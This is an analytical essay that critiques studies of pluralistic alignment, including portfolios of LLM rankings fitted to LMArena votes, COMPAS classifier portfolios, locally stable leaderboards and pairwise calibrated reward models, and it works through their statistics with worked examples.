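Two rankings would be enough to cover all 89,193 votes without any knowledge of what people like, so four to seven is not as few as it sounds. One could list the LLMs alphabetically, with huge gaps between their scores, and the other in reverse alphabetical order. For every vote, one of the two gives the actual winner a probability of winning close to 1, which covers the vote even at λ = 0.05. At λ = 0.5, any ranking and its exact reverse are enough, even without large gaps. Moondra and colleagues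 selected portfolios of four or five rankings at that threshold, aiming to cover only 95% of votes.

The rankings don't need to be opposites either. Take five independent random orderings of the LLMs, again with near-certain predictions. Each has a 50% chance of placing the winner of a given vote above the loser, so all five get it wrong with probability 1/32. On average they cover

1 − 1/32 = 96.9%

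of the votes, whatever people voted for.

Fitted rankings aren't certain about every pair. Suppose each ranking makes a confident prediction on a share s of the votes and gets half of those right, which is no better than guessing. Then k independent rankings cover 1 − (1 − s/2)^k of the votes. Six of them reach 95% if s is 79%, and seven if s is 70%. These are the portfolio sizes in the table at the stricter thresholds. The rankings in the study also had advantages over the random ones, because an algorithm picked them out of 389 for their coverage and scored them on the same votes that Moondra and colleagues had used to fit them.

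The selected rankings may still be meaningful, but coverage of 96% can't establish that there are five real groups of users, since the figure would be about the same if there were none. As with the pair of opposite classifiers in the previous section, nobody has to pick the right ranking before the vote.

### Why the global ranking covers only 21%

The other half of the comparison is misleading too. If all users agree about two LLMs, each picking the first 60% of the time, the best possible prediction is 60%. At λ = 0.35, that prediction covers no votes, because it gives neither outcome a 65% chance. Two overconfident rankings that contradict each other would cover every vote.

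Arena's votes include many close match-ups because Chiang and colleagues deliberately collected more votes on pairs of LLMs with similar performance, where the better one was harder to identify. Moondra and colleagues accept that this explains some of the global ranking's cautious predictions, but not the differences they find between languages.

Multiplying all the global ranking's scores by 100 would raise its coverage without improving the ranking. The LLMs would stay in the same order, but most predictions would become nearly certain, so the ranking would cover almost every vote in which the higher-placed LLM won. That could be up to about 64% of the votes, roughly three times the original coverage, even though the probabilities would be absurdly overconfident. Log loss, the usual training loss, would get much worse.

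#### Votes that cancel

The 64% comes from a figure that Moondra and colleagues offer as evidence of conflict. They pair up opposing votes on the same two LLMs and find that 72.28% of decisive votes cancel out. If one LLM beats another in 64 votes out of 100, the 36 votes for the loser cancel 36 of the votes for the winner, so 72% of the votes cancel. The 72.28% figure therefore means that the more popular LLM in each pair won about 64% of the votes on average. Their abstract instead says that "nearly two-thirds" of votes cancel, which would make the average about 67%, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

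A single ranking predicts a 64% majority for the higher-ranked of two LLMs about 100 points apart on Arena's scale. Users who all share the same noisy ranking could therefore produce as many cancelling votes as users whose rankings differ.

The votes that cancel out are rarely about the same prompt, since prompts almost never recur across pairs of LLMs, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes. One person may prefer Claude's code and another may prefer Gemini's poem, yet each might have agreed with the other's vote. Some votes are also close to arbitrary. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and users chose a winner 79% of the time even though the replies were often nearly identical.

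#### The fifty indistinguishable LLMs

Moondra and colleagues also write that the top 50 LLMs in the global ranking are statistically indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 0.53. The 0.53 figure comes from the faulty conversion of a 50-point lead mentioned earlier. Such a lead gives a 57% chance of winning on the standard scale, which *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) also uses for a French arena.

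The study's own results confirm that the standard scale is the right one. Its global scores run from 1,144 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 867 for Magistral, a gap of 277 points. Under the study's conversion table, that gap gives the top LLM only a 67% chance of beating the bottom one, so the global ranking could never give a winner a 70% chance. But Moondra and colleagues report that it does so for 10% or 11% of the votes. Their coverage figures must therefore use the standard scale, on which a 277-point gap means an 83% chance.

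The 50-point gap comes from Arena's live site, which lists far more LLMs than the 52 in the study. In the study's ranking, the gap between first and fiftieth is 268 points, which means the top LLM should beat the fiftieth in 82% of match-ups. The ranking therefore separates the best LLMs from the worst quite clearly.

### Whose votes the five rankings fit

At every threshold below 0.5, neither selection method picked any ranking that Moondra and colleagues had fitted to English votes, to votes in the Germanic family that includes English, or to a task across all languages. Yet slightly more than half of the prompts were in English, according to LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called. If the portfolio described real preference groups, one would expect the largest group of voters to have its own ranking.

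The five rankings at λ = 0.35 come from Thai prompts, creative prompts in Dutch, maths in Japanese, code in Arabic and domain knowledge in Romanian. To cover 95% of all votes, they have to cover about nine in ten of the English ones. A simple explanation is that the rankings make extreme predictions in different directions, so each covers votes that the others miss. This seems more plausible than English speakers dividing into groups that share the tastes of Thai users or of people who write creative prompts in Dutch.

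Small groups produce extreme predictions by chance. The 52 LLMs form 1,326 possible pairs, so a group of 50 votes leaves almost all of them without a vote. If those votes were coin flips between randomly drawn pairs, on average about 12 LLMs would win every vote they appeared in, 12 would lose every vote, and 7 wouldn't appear at all. Moondra and colleagues maximise a likelihood with no penalty to keep the scores of unbeaten LLMs finite, so in practice the software stops at some very large number.

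This seems to have happened in the reported scores. Moondra and colleagues found that grouping by language increased the range of scores by two orders of magnitude, and took it as a sign of "very consistent rankings". A hundred times the global range is about 28,000 points. On either version of the scale, that implies odds of at least 10^30 to one that the top LLM beats the bottom one, which is more agreement than any group of people would have about two chatbots.

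More votes make scores more reliable, but slowly. In a group of 500, each LLM has about 19 votes, and chance alone gives its score a standard error of around 80 points, which is large next to the global range of 277. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, by Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Arena, puts the number of votes needed for a stable ranking of a single category at 3,000 to 5,000. That is 60 to 100 times the minimum of 50 in the portfolio study.

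Hardly any language meets it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses the same release but keeps only 23 LLMs, so that each pair has enough votes. That leaves 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese, the four most common languages. The five-ranking portfolio includes none of these four, and four of its five groups are each limited to one kind of task in one language. Even English can run short of votes per pair. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) keeps only the first vote of each conversation and drops ties and very long texts. When it tried limiting the remaining votes to English, just three pairs of LLMs still had 100 or more.

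Moondra and colleagues give an example of the problem. In the Italian creative-writing group, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an experimental Amazon model. Nobody in the group compared an LLM from the first pair with one from the second. The BT ranking nevertheless puts all four in order, with Llama first and o3 second. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general obstacle to ranking LLMs separately for each context. The votes in any one context cover only some of the pairs, so a statistical model has to estimate the rest, and its errors affect which LLMs are chosen as winners.

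### How much language matters

Two comparisons support grouping votes by language. Rankings for a language or language family spread the LLMs much further apart than rankings for votes grouped randomly, by hour or by task. They also predict the votes in their own group better than the global ranking does, with higher probabilities for the winners and lower log loss.

The second comparison tests the language rankings on the same votes Moondra and colleagues fitted them to, so a language ranking would do better even if language had no effect. With 50 votes decided by coin flips, the advantage would be very large. A BT model can give a probability near 1 to the outcome of any vote that isn't part of a cycle, and on average over 40 of the 50 votes wouldn't be. The log loss for those votes would be close to zero even though their outcomes were random.

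The effect is smaller in larger groups. Fitting 51 free scores to coin-flip votes reduces the total loss by about 25, which is 0.05 per vote in a group of 500 and 0.005 in a group of 5,000. A clearly lower log loss for a language's own ranking would therefore be evidence that its voters' preferences differ if the language has many votes, but not if it has only 60.

Random groups would be a good control if they were the same size as the language groups, but the study's text doesn't give the sizes of its random or hourly groups. If "hourly" refers to the hour of the day, there are 24 groups with about 4,500 votes each, and their rankings should be close to the global one. Random groups of 50 votes would have produced extreme scores, as the smallest language groups do. The study's random groups had much smaller ranges of scores, so they were probably larger. If so, comparing them with the language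 groups can't separate the effect of language from the effect of group size.

Another result is evidence against a strong language effect. Moondra and colleagues measured the global ranking's coverage separately for each language with at least 100 votes, at λ = 0.45. If preferences differed greatly between languages, a ranking dominated by English votes should fit languages with few votes worse. They found almost no relationship between a language's number of votes and its coverage. Coverage varied between languages, but some variation is inevitable, since the standard error for a language with 100 votes is about 5 percentage points.

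The largest reversals are also the least reliable. Grok 4 ranks third globally and last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa, but it came out on 9 July and had at most about two weeks of votes before the data end. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, one of the pairs with the sharpest disagreement is Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4. Claude won most of the 54 votes in English, while Gemini won most of the 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. The 23 LLMs form 253 pairs, and if the LLMs in each pair were evenly matched, Polish, Russian and Chinese voters would all side against English voters in about 32 pairs by chance.

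The same paper provides some better evidence that language matters. It tests its method, which picks a mix of LLMs, on a fifth of the votes, set aside beforehand. One version of the method protects whichever language the mix serves worst. On the held-out votes, this version raised the worst-served language's win rate and lowered those of the best-served languages only a little, so differences between languages seem to persist in new votes. The test also suggests how much in-sample results can overstate a method's performance. Win rates were about 6 percentage points higher on the training votes than on the held-out votes for the ordinary version, and about 2 points higher for the protective one.

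Even a solid language effect might not reflect disagreement between users. If an LLM writes excellent English but clumsy Polish, voters with identical tastes would rank it high in English and low in Polish. A provider could still use this by sending Polish prompts to an LLM that is good at Polish, but that wouldn't help the forty users in the earlier example who wanted a longer reply in the same language as everyone else.

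### Six language models

Most people find a ranking useful only if it leads them to a good LLM, so Moondra and colleagues also built portfolios of LLMs. To do this, they had to guess how each voter would have judged LLMs the voter never saw. For each vote, they treated every ranking as a possible description of the voter, weighted in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual result. They used the weighted rankings to estimate the chance that a given LLM would have been at least as good as the winner. At λ = 0.20, an LLM covers the vote if this chance is 80% or more. The winner covers it automatically.

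| Six LLMs from | Coverage at λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|
| Greedy portfolio | 61% |
| Integer-program portfolio | 39% |
| Top of the global ranking | 21% |

These percentages can't be compared across rows. DeepSeek-R1, the first choice in the greedy portfolio, covers 29.5% of the votes alone. It is also one of the global top six, which together cover only 20.9%. Adding five LLMs to a portfolio can't make it cover fewer votes, so the rows must use different standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage by itself also differs, at 16.2% under the integer program and 10.6% under the global ranking.

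Each row probably uses its own set of rankings to score the LLMs. The greedy and integer-program rows start from rankings chosen at λ = 0.05, which make extreme predictions about nearly every pair. Those predictions would put many LLMs above the 80% mark, while the global ranking's moderate predictions would put few there. A fair comparison would score all three sets of LLMs against the same rankings. Without that comparison, the claim that six well-chosen LLMs cover twice as many votes as the global top six has no support.

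### Predicting reoffending

The COMPAS data have real individuals instead of anonymous votes, which removes one of the difficulties. Four classifiers cover 90% of defendants at λ = 0.45. At λ = 0.40, 203 of the 1,235 defendants in the study's breakdown are reoffenders, mostly young, whom no classifier in the pool covers.

These defendants may be a blind spot in the classifiers, as Moondra and colleagues believe, but accurate classifiers could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 40% of a group of defendants reoffend, and that a classifier correctly gives each member of the group a 40% chance. Its error is 0.4 for those who don't reoffend, which counts as covered, and 0.6 for those who do. Everyone left uncovered is then a reoffender, even though the classifier's estimate for the group is correct.

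The study also reports a false-positive rate of zero for a portfolio of eight classifiers that covers all defendants, compared with 21.6% for the classifier trained only for accuracy. The zero rate follows from the definition of coverage. At λ = 0.5, a covered defendant has at least one classifier on the correct side of 50%, and the comparison scores the portfolio on that classifier. A court could achieve the same rate only if it already knew who would reoffend.

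### A test that could settle it

An experiment on Arena votes could show whether a few specialised rankings really describe different users. It would need to do four things that the portfolio study did not:

1. Link each person's votes, so that a lasting difference in taste can be told apart from a careless click.
2. Fit and select the rankings on some people's votes, and test them on other people's.
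3. Repeat the whole procedure with the group labels shuffled among the votes. This keeps every group the same size but removes any connection with language or task.
4. Choose a ranking for each test vote before looking at the result, using only the prompt or the person's earlier votes.

The score should be log loss on the test votes, because coverage favours overconfidence. Shuffling takes the least effort of the four and needs no new data. If the shuffled groups also yield five rankings that cover 96% of votes, the original result has no bearing on language.

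Linking votes is harder but possible. The 2025 release labels sessions, and LMArena assumes that the votes in a session generally come from one person. About 30% of votes follow an earlier one in the same session. These aren't clean repeat measurements, because after a decisive vote the site gives the winning reply to both of the next two LLMs as context. This affects the results, with every Gemini model scoring lower when LMArena includes the later votes. An older release would suit the purpose better. LMSYS (2023), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, published 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023 with an anonymised ID for each user. The LLMs in it are obsolete, but that matters little if the question is whether people differ consistently.

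Frick and colleagues have already met two of the four conditions, but for prompts rather than people. They trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to produce a separate BT ranking for each prompt. In predicting 41,507 held-out votes, the model improved on the global ranking by several times as much as the global ranking improved on a coin flip. They also used it on the live site to choose an LLM for each prompt before anyone voted. The best version scored 1,389 points, against 1,364 for the strongest single LLM it could choose, which means it would win about 54% of votes between the two.

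So specialised rankings can beat a global one on new votes. But this method makes a separate ranking for every prompt, whereas a portfolio would have only five. It also pools information across all 1.5 million votes, whereas the portfolio study fits each small group separately. Two people who type the same prompt get the same ranking, and only linked votes can show whether they would consistently want different LLMs.

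## Making sure sizeable groups are represented

Moondra and colleagues describe the users a portfolio doesn't cover as outliers. That is fair if each has a different unusual taste, but less so if they all want the same thing and one more specialised model would have served them all.

Suppose a provider has 100 users and picks five specialists greedily, each time choosing the one that covers the most users not yet covered. This method can't leave out 20 users whom a single unchosen specialist would have covered. If it did, those 20 would have been uncovered at every step, so that specialist would always have added at least 20 users. Each specialist picked must then have added at least 20 too, and the five together would have covered all 100 users, including those 20.

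Greedily picking k specialists never leaves out everyone in a group of at least 1/k of the users if one specialist would cover the whole group. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, call this property *justified representation*. They study elections in which voters list the candidates they approve of and a rule picks a committee of k. In one of their examples, 51% of voters approve the same k candidates and the other 49% approve a different set. Picking the k candidates with the most approvals gives the 49% none of their candidates, while greedy selection would give them at least one.

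The threshold can be slightly lower. The users added by the five picks and the group left out cannot total more than 100, so a group of 17 is too large to be left out (5 × 17 + 17 = 102). With k picks, any group of more than 1/(k+1) of the users is therefore sure to be represented.

A portfolio with the highest possible coverage has the same property. If it left out 20 such users, it would cover at most 80, so at least one of its five members could be removed with a loss of no more than 16 users. Replacing that member with the missing specialist would add 20, so the original portfolio could not have had the highest coverage.

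### What a group can count on

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. A group that makes up 5% of users can rely on it only if the portfolio has at least 20 specialists. Under the definition in *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (2021), a group also counts as represented if the portfolio covers just one of its members. Greedy selection does a bit better. *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization* (2024) proves that it covers at least n/k² members for n users and k specialists, which means 4 of the 20 in the example, though the other 16 may get nothing.

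The guarantee also depends on the candidate pool. Some COMPAS defendants had no suitable classifier in the pool, so no selection rule could have represented them, however large their group.

Finally, a guarantee of representation is only as meaningful as the measure of coverage behind it. Five random rankings of the LLMs on Arena cover about 97% of votes, so they can't leave a fifth of them uncovered. The guarantee adds nothing for portfolios with coverage that high. It matters more when the error threshold is strict and many users remain uncovered.

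### When users rank the models

Coverage requires a threshold for "good enough". Haghtalab and colleagues avoid choosing one by asking whether users would prefer an LLM outside the portfolio. They call a portfolio of k LLMs *locally stable* if, for every excluded LLM, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k members. The condition comes from *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017). In the earlier example, 40% of users have exactly the reverse ranking of the other 60%. The top three LLMs in the Bradley–Terry (BT) ranking are not locally stable there, because 40% of users prefer the last-placed LLM to all three, which exceeds the 33% limit.

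Sometimes no portfolio passes. This example extends one in *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019). Half of the users rank the LLMs a, b, c and d above all others, and the other half rank e, f, g and h above all others. Within the first half, four rankings are equally common: abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. The second half has the same pattern. If there are three places, one half gets at most one of its LLMs. If that LLM is b, everyone in that half except the users with bcda prefers a. These users are 37.5% of all users, which is more than a third. Choosing a, c or d instead leads to the same problem.

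The practical aim is therefore *approximate* stability, where at most γ/k of users prefer any one excluded LLM. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) proves that a portfolio with γ = 32 always exists, even for much more general kinds of preference, but its method needs every user's full preferences. Haghtalab and colleagues adapt the method to a leaderboard, where the provider can only ask users to compare two LLMs at a time.

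### Choosing LLMs round by round

The algorithm fills about half of the k places in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. Each round has three steps:

1. Take the users whom earlier rounds have not satisfied, and compute a *stable lottery* for them. This is a random way of drawing a group of LLMs, as many as the round has places. For any LLM outside the draw, the average share of these users who prefer it to everything in the draw is at most about one divided by the number of places. Unlike a stable portfolio, a stable lottery always exists.
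2. Keep the possible draw that satisfies the most users. A user counts as satisfied if they like this group at least as much as a fresh draw from the lottery at least a quarter of the time.
3. Pass the remaining users on to the next round.

At most about a quarter of the users in a round stay unsatisfied. For any given user, a random draw has at most a one-in-four chance of being among that user's worst quarter of draws. A random draw therefore leaves at most a quarter of users unsatisfied on average, so at least one possible draw leaves no more than a quarter unsatisfied.

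Satisfied users may still prefer some excluded LLM, but not many of them can prefer the same one. A satisfied user who prefers LLM *a* to the chosen group also prefers *a* to at least a quarter of the lottery's draws. In a round with s places, users on average prefer *a* to at most 1/s of the draws, so at most a fraction 4/s of users can prefer it to at least a quarter of them.

The first round has k/2 places, so at most 8/k of users are satisfied and still prefer *a*. The second has k/4 places, which gives 16/k, but only a quarter of users are left, so this adds 4/k. The third adds 2/k, and the total approaches

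8/k + 4/k + 2/k + … = 16/k

This is where the factor of 16 comes from. The real factor is higher because the algorithm estimates everything from samples. Haghtalab and colleagues give 19 for a sampling error of 0.01 and 39 for an error of 0.05.

This guarantee rules nothing out for a portfolio of 16 LLMs or fewer, because 16/k is then at least 100%. With 20 LLMs, it still allows 80% of users to prefer the same excluded LLM. *A few good choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) proves that better portfolios exist, because there is always a set of five candidates such that no other candidate is preferred to all five by a majority. That corresponds to a factor of 2.5 instead of 16, though the result assumes complete rankings.

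The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k, but the constant factor is large. To check whether a user is satisfied, the provider draws several groups from the lottery. The user finds their favourite in each group and compares it with their favourite in the chosen group. In one simulated run with k = 5, the algorithm sampled 18,540 users, who made a median of 38 comparisons each and a maximum of 98. That is far more than Arena's users typically provide.

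### From portfolios to one ranking

Some people try the top two LLMs on a leaderboard and others try the top ten, so Haghtalab and colleagues want every top-k to be approximately stable. Their first method builds separate portfolios of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and lists them one after another, leaving out repeats. The top seven always include the whole portfolio of four, because the first three portfolios contain at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 LLMs. Anyone who prefers an excluded LLM to all seven also prefers it to those four, so the top seven are at least as stable as the portfolio of four in absolute terms.

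Using a ranking weakens the guarantee by another factor of up to four because the top 14, for example, may contain the portfolio of four but not all of the portfolio of eight. The proven factor for a ranking is therefore about 64, which guarantees nothing until k exceeds 64.

A simpler method adds one LLM at a time for the users who are still unsatisfied. It has no strong guarantee, but it did slightly better in the simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues describe it as needing fewer users. In their example runs, however, it sampled more users (74,150 against 39,080), though each made fewer comparisons (a median of 5 instead of 24).

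### Simulated Arena users

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the rankings on users simulated from Arena data. They fitted a BT ranking of the top 20 LLMs to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user belongs to one category and has a ranking that varies randomly around that category's ranking. A ranking's probability is multiplied by φ for each pair of LLMs it reverses, so most users stay close to their category's ranking at φ = 0.1 and vary widely at φ = 0.9.

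| φ | BT ranking | Both new rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | fails at k = 4 and 5 | stable at every k |
| 0.5 | fails at k = 5 | stable at every k |
| 0.9 | stable at every k | stable at every k |

The new rankings do far better here than you would expect from the proven factor of 64. At φ = 0.9 even the BT ranking passes, because tastes vary so much that few users agree on any one excluded LLM.

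The problem at k = 4 and 5 is that the portfolio leaves out the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The preview comes first in two categories that make up 30% of the users, but it is sixth in the BT ranking. At φ = 0.1, about 27% of all users rank it first, which is below the limit for three LLMs (33%) but above the limits for four (25%) and five (20%). The problem disappears at k = 6, when the preview joins the portfolio.

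This exclusion is rather mild. The second choice in one of the two categories is the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tops the BT ranking, and in the other it is ChatGPT-4o, which comes second. Local stability measures how many users would prefer something else but not how much they would gain. In the example run at φ = 0.1, the one-at-a-time method ranked the preview second, so someone who tries the top two LLMs gets two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

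A second set of simulations, with randomly generated groups, tested a provider that picks each group's favourite. This works when each group is uniform but fails at φ = 0.9, because many members' own favourites differ from their group's. A specialist for each group is therefore not enough if the members of a group are only loosely alike.

None of these tests used a real person's ranking. The simulated groups differ by type of prompt, and the votes behind them can't show whether the same people would disagree about the same prompt. Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run their algorithm on the recorded Arena votes because it chooses each comparison based on earlier answers from the same user and others. They also assume that a user always gives the same answer about the same two LLMs, although real users may prefer one for code and the other for poems.

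They also considered a stricter rule, under which a group twice as large gets twice as many places. They prove that no algorithm can reliably check this rule for a portfolio of k LLMs if users rank at most k LLMs at a time. This matters less for specialists than for a parliament, because a user who already has a suitable specialist gains little from a second one, unless the group's members want different things.

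### Matching the proportions

A provider may want a portfolio to reflect how common each view is, which neither coverage nor local stability requires. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose doing this with several reward models r_1, …, r_k, each with a weight α_j. The weights sum to 1. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, let

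p̂ = the total weight of the reward models that score y above y′

p* = the share of people who prefer y to y′

The portfolio is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if the average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε.

For the medicine question, 60% of users want the short reply. A single reward model that favours the short reply gives p̂ = 1 and an error of 0.16. Adding a second model that favours the long reply, and weighting the two models 0.6 and 0.4, reduces the error to zero.

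A single Bradley-Terry reward model could also predict 60%, but this definition counts only which response it scores higher. Halpern and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a policy trained with a weak drift penalty nearly always gives the higher-scoring response. With a stronger penalty, the definition exaggerates how one-sided a single policy would be.

#### How many reward models it takes

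About 1/(4ε) reward models are enough to keep the average squared error within ε, however many people, prompts and responses there are. If we pick k people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of 1/k, the share of them who prefer one response in a pair has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of the whole population who prefer it, as in any opinion poll. This error is at most 1/(4k) for every pair, so its average over all pairs is too. At least one set of k people must have an error no larger than that average.

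Five reward models can reduce the error to 0.05, a typical miss of 22 percentage points. Guaranteeing a typical miss of 10 points takes 25 models. The proof shows that such a portfolio exists but not how to build one, since a provider doesn't have anyone's true reward function to copy.

Finding an exactly calibrated portfolio is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP, even for one prompt with m responses and every p* known. This holds even though a solution with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward models always exists.

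Part of the difficulty is that the percentages constrain one another. For example, it can't be true that 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Each person's ranking agrees with at most two of these preferences, so the percentages can add up to at most 200%, and these add up to 210%. With more responses, there are many more such constraints. A fast method for exact calibration could also be used to test quickly whether any population could produce a given table of percentages. Halpern and colleagues show that such a test would solve a known hard problem, ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

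A calibrated portfolio can also consist of rankings that no user has. In the earlier example of two populations with identical pairwise votes, the two opposite rankings from the first population would be perfectly calibrated for the second, where no user has either ranking. The portfolio would put 40% of its weight on a ranking headed by an LLM that no user ranks first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching people's choices between two responses doesn't ensure matching their choices among several.

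### Outliers and minorities

A well-calibrated portfolio might include a reward model that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues measure this by a model's *disagreement*, the chance that it and a randomly chosen person prefer different responses. They call a reward model an outlier if its disagreement exceeds

c × (the lowest disagreement any reward model can achieve) + (c + 1)√ε

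They prove that for any c of at least 2, the outliers in an ε-calibrated portfolio have total weight at most 1/(c − 1). The provider can remove these outliers using only the portfolio's predictions, and the remaining reward models have calibration error at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))².

This is useful only if people mostly agree. If people split 60/40 on the typical pair, even the best reward model disagrees with them 40% of the time. With c = 3, the limit is then above 100%, so nothing can count as an outlier.

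When people do mostly agree, the outlier may be the reward model that serves the minority. Suppose 95% of users want the short reply and 5% want the long one, and two reward models with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 match this split exactly. The lowest possible disagreement is 5%, so with c = 11 the limit is 55%. The minority's reward model disagrees with 95% of people, so it must be removed. The resulting calibration error is only 0.0025, but the 5% lose the only reward model that suited them. A provider who removes outliers to keep out dangerous views would need another way to tell those views from harmless unusual ones.

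### Training on the remaining error

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build a portfolio by training reward models one at a time. The first learns to predict the observed share of people who prefer each response. Each later one learns to predict the remaining error, which is the observed share minus the portfolio's current p̂. After each addition, they adjust all the weights to minimise the total squared error. In the medicine example, a first reward model that favours the short reply overestimates its share by 40 points, so training pushes the second towards favouring the long one.

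The method needs no user identifiers, but it needs several people's judgments on the same two responses, which Arena's votes rarely provide. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound for new comparisons, which implies that doubling the number of reward models in a portfolio requires roughly twice as many labelled pairs for the same accuracy.

They trained up to eight reward models, all based on Llama-3-8B, on each of four data sets:

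| Data set | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

PersonalLLM uses reward models as judges, while the other three data sets use people. On prompts kept out of training, two to four reward models were enough to get a lower calibration error than any single one could. Improvement tapered off at around six models.

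The single reward model in this comparison is an ideal one that always sides with the majority, but it is easier to beat than it sounds because its p̂ is always 0 or 1, which squared error penalises heavily. Two exactly opposite reward models with equal weights would predict 50% for every pair without having learned anything. If the majority's share is p, the ideal model's error is (1 − p)² and the opposite pair's is (p − 0.5)². The difference is 0.75 − p, so the opposite pair has the lower error whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority is clearly below 75% in MultiPref, just below it in HelpSteer2, and close to it in PersonalLLM.

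The Reddit result is therefore the most convincing, since predicting 50% everywhere would do much worse there than siding with the majority. A single BT reward model scored on its predicted probabilities would be a more informative baseline. With only four judges per pair, sampling noise can also add as much as 0.0625 to the error, even for a perfectly calibrated portfolio.

Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the reward models differ. They generated 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts and ranked them with every reward model. The rankings differed noticeably, though less on the Reddit data. In hand-picked examples, the top-ranked responses varied mostly in tone and length. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, one reward model ranked a single plain sentence highest, and another ranked a careful paragraph highest. For a prompt asking for the most difficult sport,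 the first and fifth reward models ranked the same response highest. The researchers didn't train separate policies, so the experiment doesn't show how different the finished chatbots would be.

In a related method, *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) prompt an LLM to play many different characters and have each one answer a survey. A regression then picks a small weighted set of characters whose combined answers match the published percentages for real people. The characters need not correspond to any real group, as long as their weighted answers match those percentages. On held-out questions from 14 rounds of a US survey panel, the average squared error was 0.014, a typical miss of about 12 points.

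### One population, three aims

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C. Half of the users rank them ABC, 30% rank them BCA and 20% rank them CBA. The provider can build specialists for only two of the three groups. A specialist covers the users whose favourite reply it ranks first.

| Specialists | Users covered | Users who prefer the missing reply to both others | Lowest calibration error |
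|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 20% | 0.013 |
| A and C | 70% | 30% | 0.020 |
| B and C | 50% | 50% | 0.167 |

The specialists for A and B do best on every measure, but all three portfolios are locally stable because the limit with two places is 50%. A provider that aims only to avoid excluding large groups could therefore leave out the reply that half its users like best.

Calibration gives the A and B specialists equal weights, although their groups make up 50% and 30% of users. The 20% who like C best also prefer B to A, so the B specialist partly represents them.

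If a third place becomes available, adding the C specialist raises coverage to 100% and lowers the calibration error to zero. Local stability does not require adding it, since 20% is below the limit even for three places.

Suppose instead that the largest group, with 50% of users, consists of five groups of 10% that each need their own specialist. The two specialists that cover the most users are then those for the 30% and the 20%. Selecting them leaves half of all users without a specialist but doesn't break any guarantee, because no single missing specialist would serve more than 10% of users.

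Matching proportions also does little for individuals unless each one gets the right specialist. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the three original specialists are perfectly calibrated. If the provider picks one at random for each request, according to those weights, the chance that a user gets their own group's specialist is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%

Giving everybody the A specialist would suit 50%.

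## Matching each user to a specialist

A portfolio reaches its full coverage only if every user gets the right specialist. How close it comes depends on the *assignment rule*, which the provider uses to choose a specialist before the user has judged the answer. If the rule is bad enough, users would be better off with the aggregate model.

### How often the match has to be right

Suppose a provider has two specialists. The right one predicts 80% of a user's choices, the wrong one predicts 30%, and the aggregate model predicts 60%. If the rule picks the right specialist with probability q, the average accuracy is

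0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q

This is above 0.6 only if q is more than 60%. In general, the break-even point is

q = (aggregate − wrong) / (right − wrong)

Assigning specialists by coin toss gives 55%, which is worse than using the aggregate model alone. If 60% of users belong to one type, giving everyone that type's specialist only matches the aggregate. To do better, the matching rule has to use information about the individual user.

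The break-even point can also differ between types. Suppose the aggregate predicts 70% of the choices of the larger type (60% of users) and 45% of those of the smaller type, which still averages 60%. The rule must be right more than 80% of the time to help the larger type, but only more than 30% of the time to help the smaller one. A rule that is right 75% of the time for both types brings prediction accuracy to 67.5% for everyone, so the smaller type gains 22.5 points and the larger type loses 2.5.

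Assigning a user to the wrong specialist does less harm when the specialists are milder. If the wrong specialist still predicted 50% of choices, the assignment rule would need to be right only a third of the time. A provider can also keep the aggregate as a fallback and use a specialist only when it is more than 60% sure of a user's type.

### What a few answers reveal

One way to find a user's type is to show them two replies that the types judge differently. Suppose the two types are equally common, each answer points to the right one 70% of the time, and the provider goes with the majority of the answers. With three answers, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, for a total of 78.4%. Using the specialists above, the results are:

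| Answers | Right type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 70% | 65% |
| 3 | 78% | 69% |
| 5 | 84% | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% |

A single answer is enough to beat the aggregate here. A second answer adds nothing by itself, because it either agrees with the first or cancels it. The calculation assumes the answers are independent, but someone in a hurry might pick the shorter reply five times in a row and want the longer one the next day.

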